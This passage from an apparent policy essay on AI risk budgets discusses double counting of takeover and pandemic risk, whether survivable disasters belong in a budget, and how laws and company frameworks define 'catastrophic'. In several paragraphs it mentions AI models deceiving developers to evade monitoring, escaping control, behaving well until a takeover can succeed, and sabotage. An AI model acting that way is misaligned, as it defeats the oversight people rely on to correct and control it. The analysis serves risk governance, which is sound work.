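These comparisons treat the pandemic and the takeover as unrelated, but a disaster could weaken the institutions that keep AI under control. Suppose takeover risk over the decade is 0.8% if no earlier disaster happens and 4.8% if one does, and that the disaster has a 5% chance of happening. The total takeover risk is

0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 4.8% = 1.0%.

Without the possibility of the disaster, the total takeover risk would be 0.8%, so the 1.0% already includes 0.2 percentage points from the disaster. An assessor who added a severity weight for the disaster making a takeover more likely would count those 0.2 points twice. She may add only the disaster's other harms, such as the deaths it causes directly and the chance that civilisation collapses and never recovers. If those harms come to 0.3 points, the right total is 1.3, and counting the takeover effect again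 would give 1.5.

She could also enter 0.8 points for takeovers that would happen even without the disaster and 0.5 for the disaster with all its effects, which still totals 1.3 points. This layout is more useful for deciding what to prevent, because it shows the full benefit of preventing the disaster. But to check a ceiling on takeovers, she needs the full 1.0%, because a takeover that follows a pandemic is just as bad as one that doesn't.

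The same calculation changes the result when the budget counts only existential failures. If careless releases raised the chance of the disaster to 20%, total takeover risk would be 0.80 × 0.8% + 0.20 × 4.8%, or 1.6%. The company would exceed a 1% ceiling on takeover risk, even if that ceiling gave no weight to the disaster's victims.

In the earlier estimates, about 0.03 points of the pandemic's entry came from the chance that it would lead to a great-power war and so raise existential risk. If the takeover entry already covers takeovers after such a war, the assessor should subtract their share of the 0.03 points to avoid counting them twice.

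Double counting can also happen when two entries describe one event. If an AI system releases a pathogen as a step in a successful takeover, the event belongs only under takeover, not also under pandemics. On an FN-curve, the frequency of 500 million or more deaths already includes extinction, so adding the frequency of extinction to it would count extinction twice. Separate ceilings avoid most of these problems because nobody adds the entries. A pandemic can count in full against its own ceiling while its effect on AI control counts against the takeover ceiling.

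### Whether lesser disasters belong in the budget

One argument for including lesser disasters is that people can observe them. HSE, for example, can compare its limits with actual workplace death rates. It sets the highest tolerable risk of death for workers at one in 1,000 a year, and in 1999/2000 the actual rate was about one in 21,000 in construction and one in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. Nobody can check a 1% ceiling on takeover risk this way, because a permanent takeover can happen only once.

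This is a better argument for tracking small failures than for including the pandemic, since a pandemic that kills 500 million people is also far too rare to measure. Useful records would have to come from incidents that kill a few people or nobody, and some should soon exist. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of AI safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York regulators must do the same from 2028. Reportable incidents include harmless ones in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

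Small failures may also reveal faults that could cause much larger ones. If a model gets past its developer's monitoring to steal money, the same weakness might one day let a stronger model escape control. However, a misaligned system capable of planning a takeover might behave well until it was likely to succeed, and systems that cause trouble early could be quite different from those that eventually seize power. A good record would then be weak evidence that the most capable systems are safe. It is better evidence of what weaker systems can do, since a system that cannot cause even a moderate disaster probably cannot take over the world.

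There is also a political argument. Beckstead's GiveWell post suggests that survivable disasters may be easier than extinction to think about, prepare for and win support for addressing. A limit that officials understand is more likely to survive a change of government, even if it covers fewer risks.

The main worry about including survivable catastrophes is that familiar disasters will draw attention away from the existential entry. Safety teams have limited time, and they can usually say far more about the next cyberattack than about an AI takeover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on its most serious risks, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that it has other safeguards against smaller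 harms. This is a sensible precaution, though OpenAI does not claim to have measured whether a lower bar would divert attention from those risks.

A separate or fixed ceiling on takeover risk protects the existential entry in the budget, but it doesn't ensure that a safety team spends time on that risk. A regulator could therefore require a separate assessment of takeover risk, with its own staff and deadline.

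Critics also object that a budget covering several kinds of disaster invites trades between unlike harms, such as accepting more takeover risk in return for fewer pandemics. HSE similarly notes that purely cost-benefit rules set no upper bound on a risk, although society regards some risks as unacceptable however large the benefits. The objection to trades is strong against a single weighted total, but much weaker against separate ceilings, which forbid such trades, or a fixed takeover ceiling, which allows them only while takeover risk stays below the limit.

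### The word "catastrophic" in laws and company policies

Some people who work on AI safety prefer to talk about avoiding catastrophe because they can make their case without first winning an argument about extinction. Others reply that the word is far too broad, since a bank that lost $500 million might call the loss a catastrophe. They also suspect that AI companies like the word because it lets them avoid mentioning extinction or human disempowerment.

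Current laws give the critics some support. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's main law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Both a takeover and an attack that killed 51 people could meet this definition. The single-incident requirement excludes the small, accumulating harms that worry Kasirzadeh.

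The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same thresholds. The original version referred to "critical harms" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators have since replaced that wording, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

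OpenAI adopted almost the same threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet these laws and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident. OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and the threshold in that policy is thousands of deaths. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

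Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declines to use the legal definition in its main safety policy and handles California's definition in separate documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as Covid. This threshold is the closest of these to the pandemic in the example budget, but it is still about 20 times smaller than that pandemic and more than 300 times smaller than extinction.

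The same policy also covers sabotage by AI systems that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Such sabotage is effectively an existential risk factor, though the policy doesn't use that term, and its inclusion shows that a company can cover the causes of a larger disaster before anyone dies. A budget could avoid much of the confusion over "catastrophic" by labelling each entry with the number of deaths and whether the damage is permanent.

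None of these thresholds is a risk budget, because neither state sets a probability of 50 deaths above which a company has to stop. In California, the definition determines which dangers large developers have to address in a published safety framework and in their risk assessments. Developers also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for most reports and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

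*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) requires a risk threshold to specify both how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI, for example, estimates the probability and severity of some harms and won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But its governance framework describes tiers of capability and gives no maximum probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms, even though the framework describes threats that could kill millions.

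Many companies also assess marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If each company compares its new model with those its rivals have already released, they can all report small increases while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Governments would therefore probably have to set any ceiling on the total risk from all developers.
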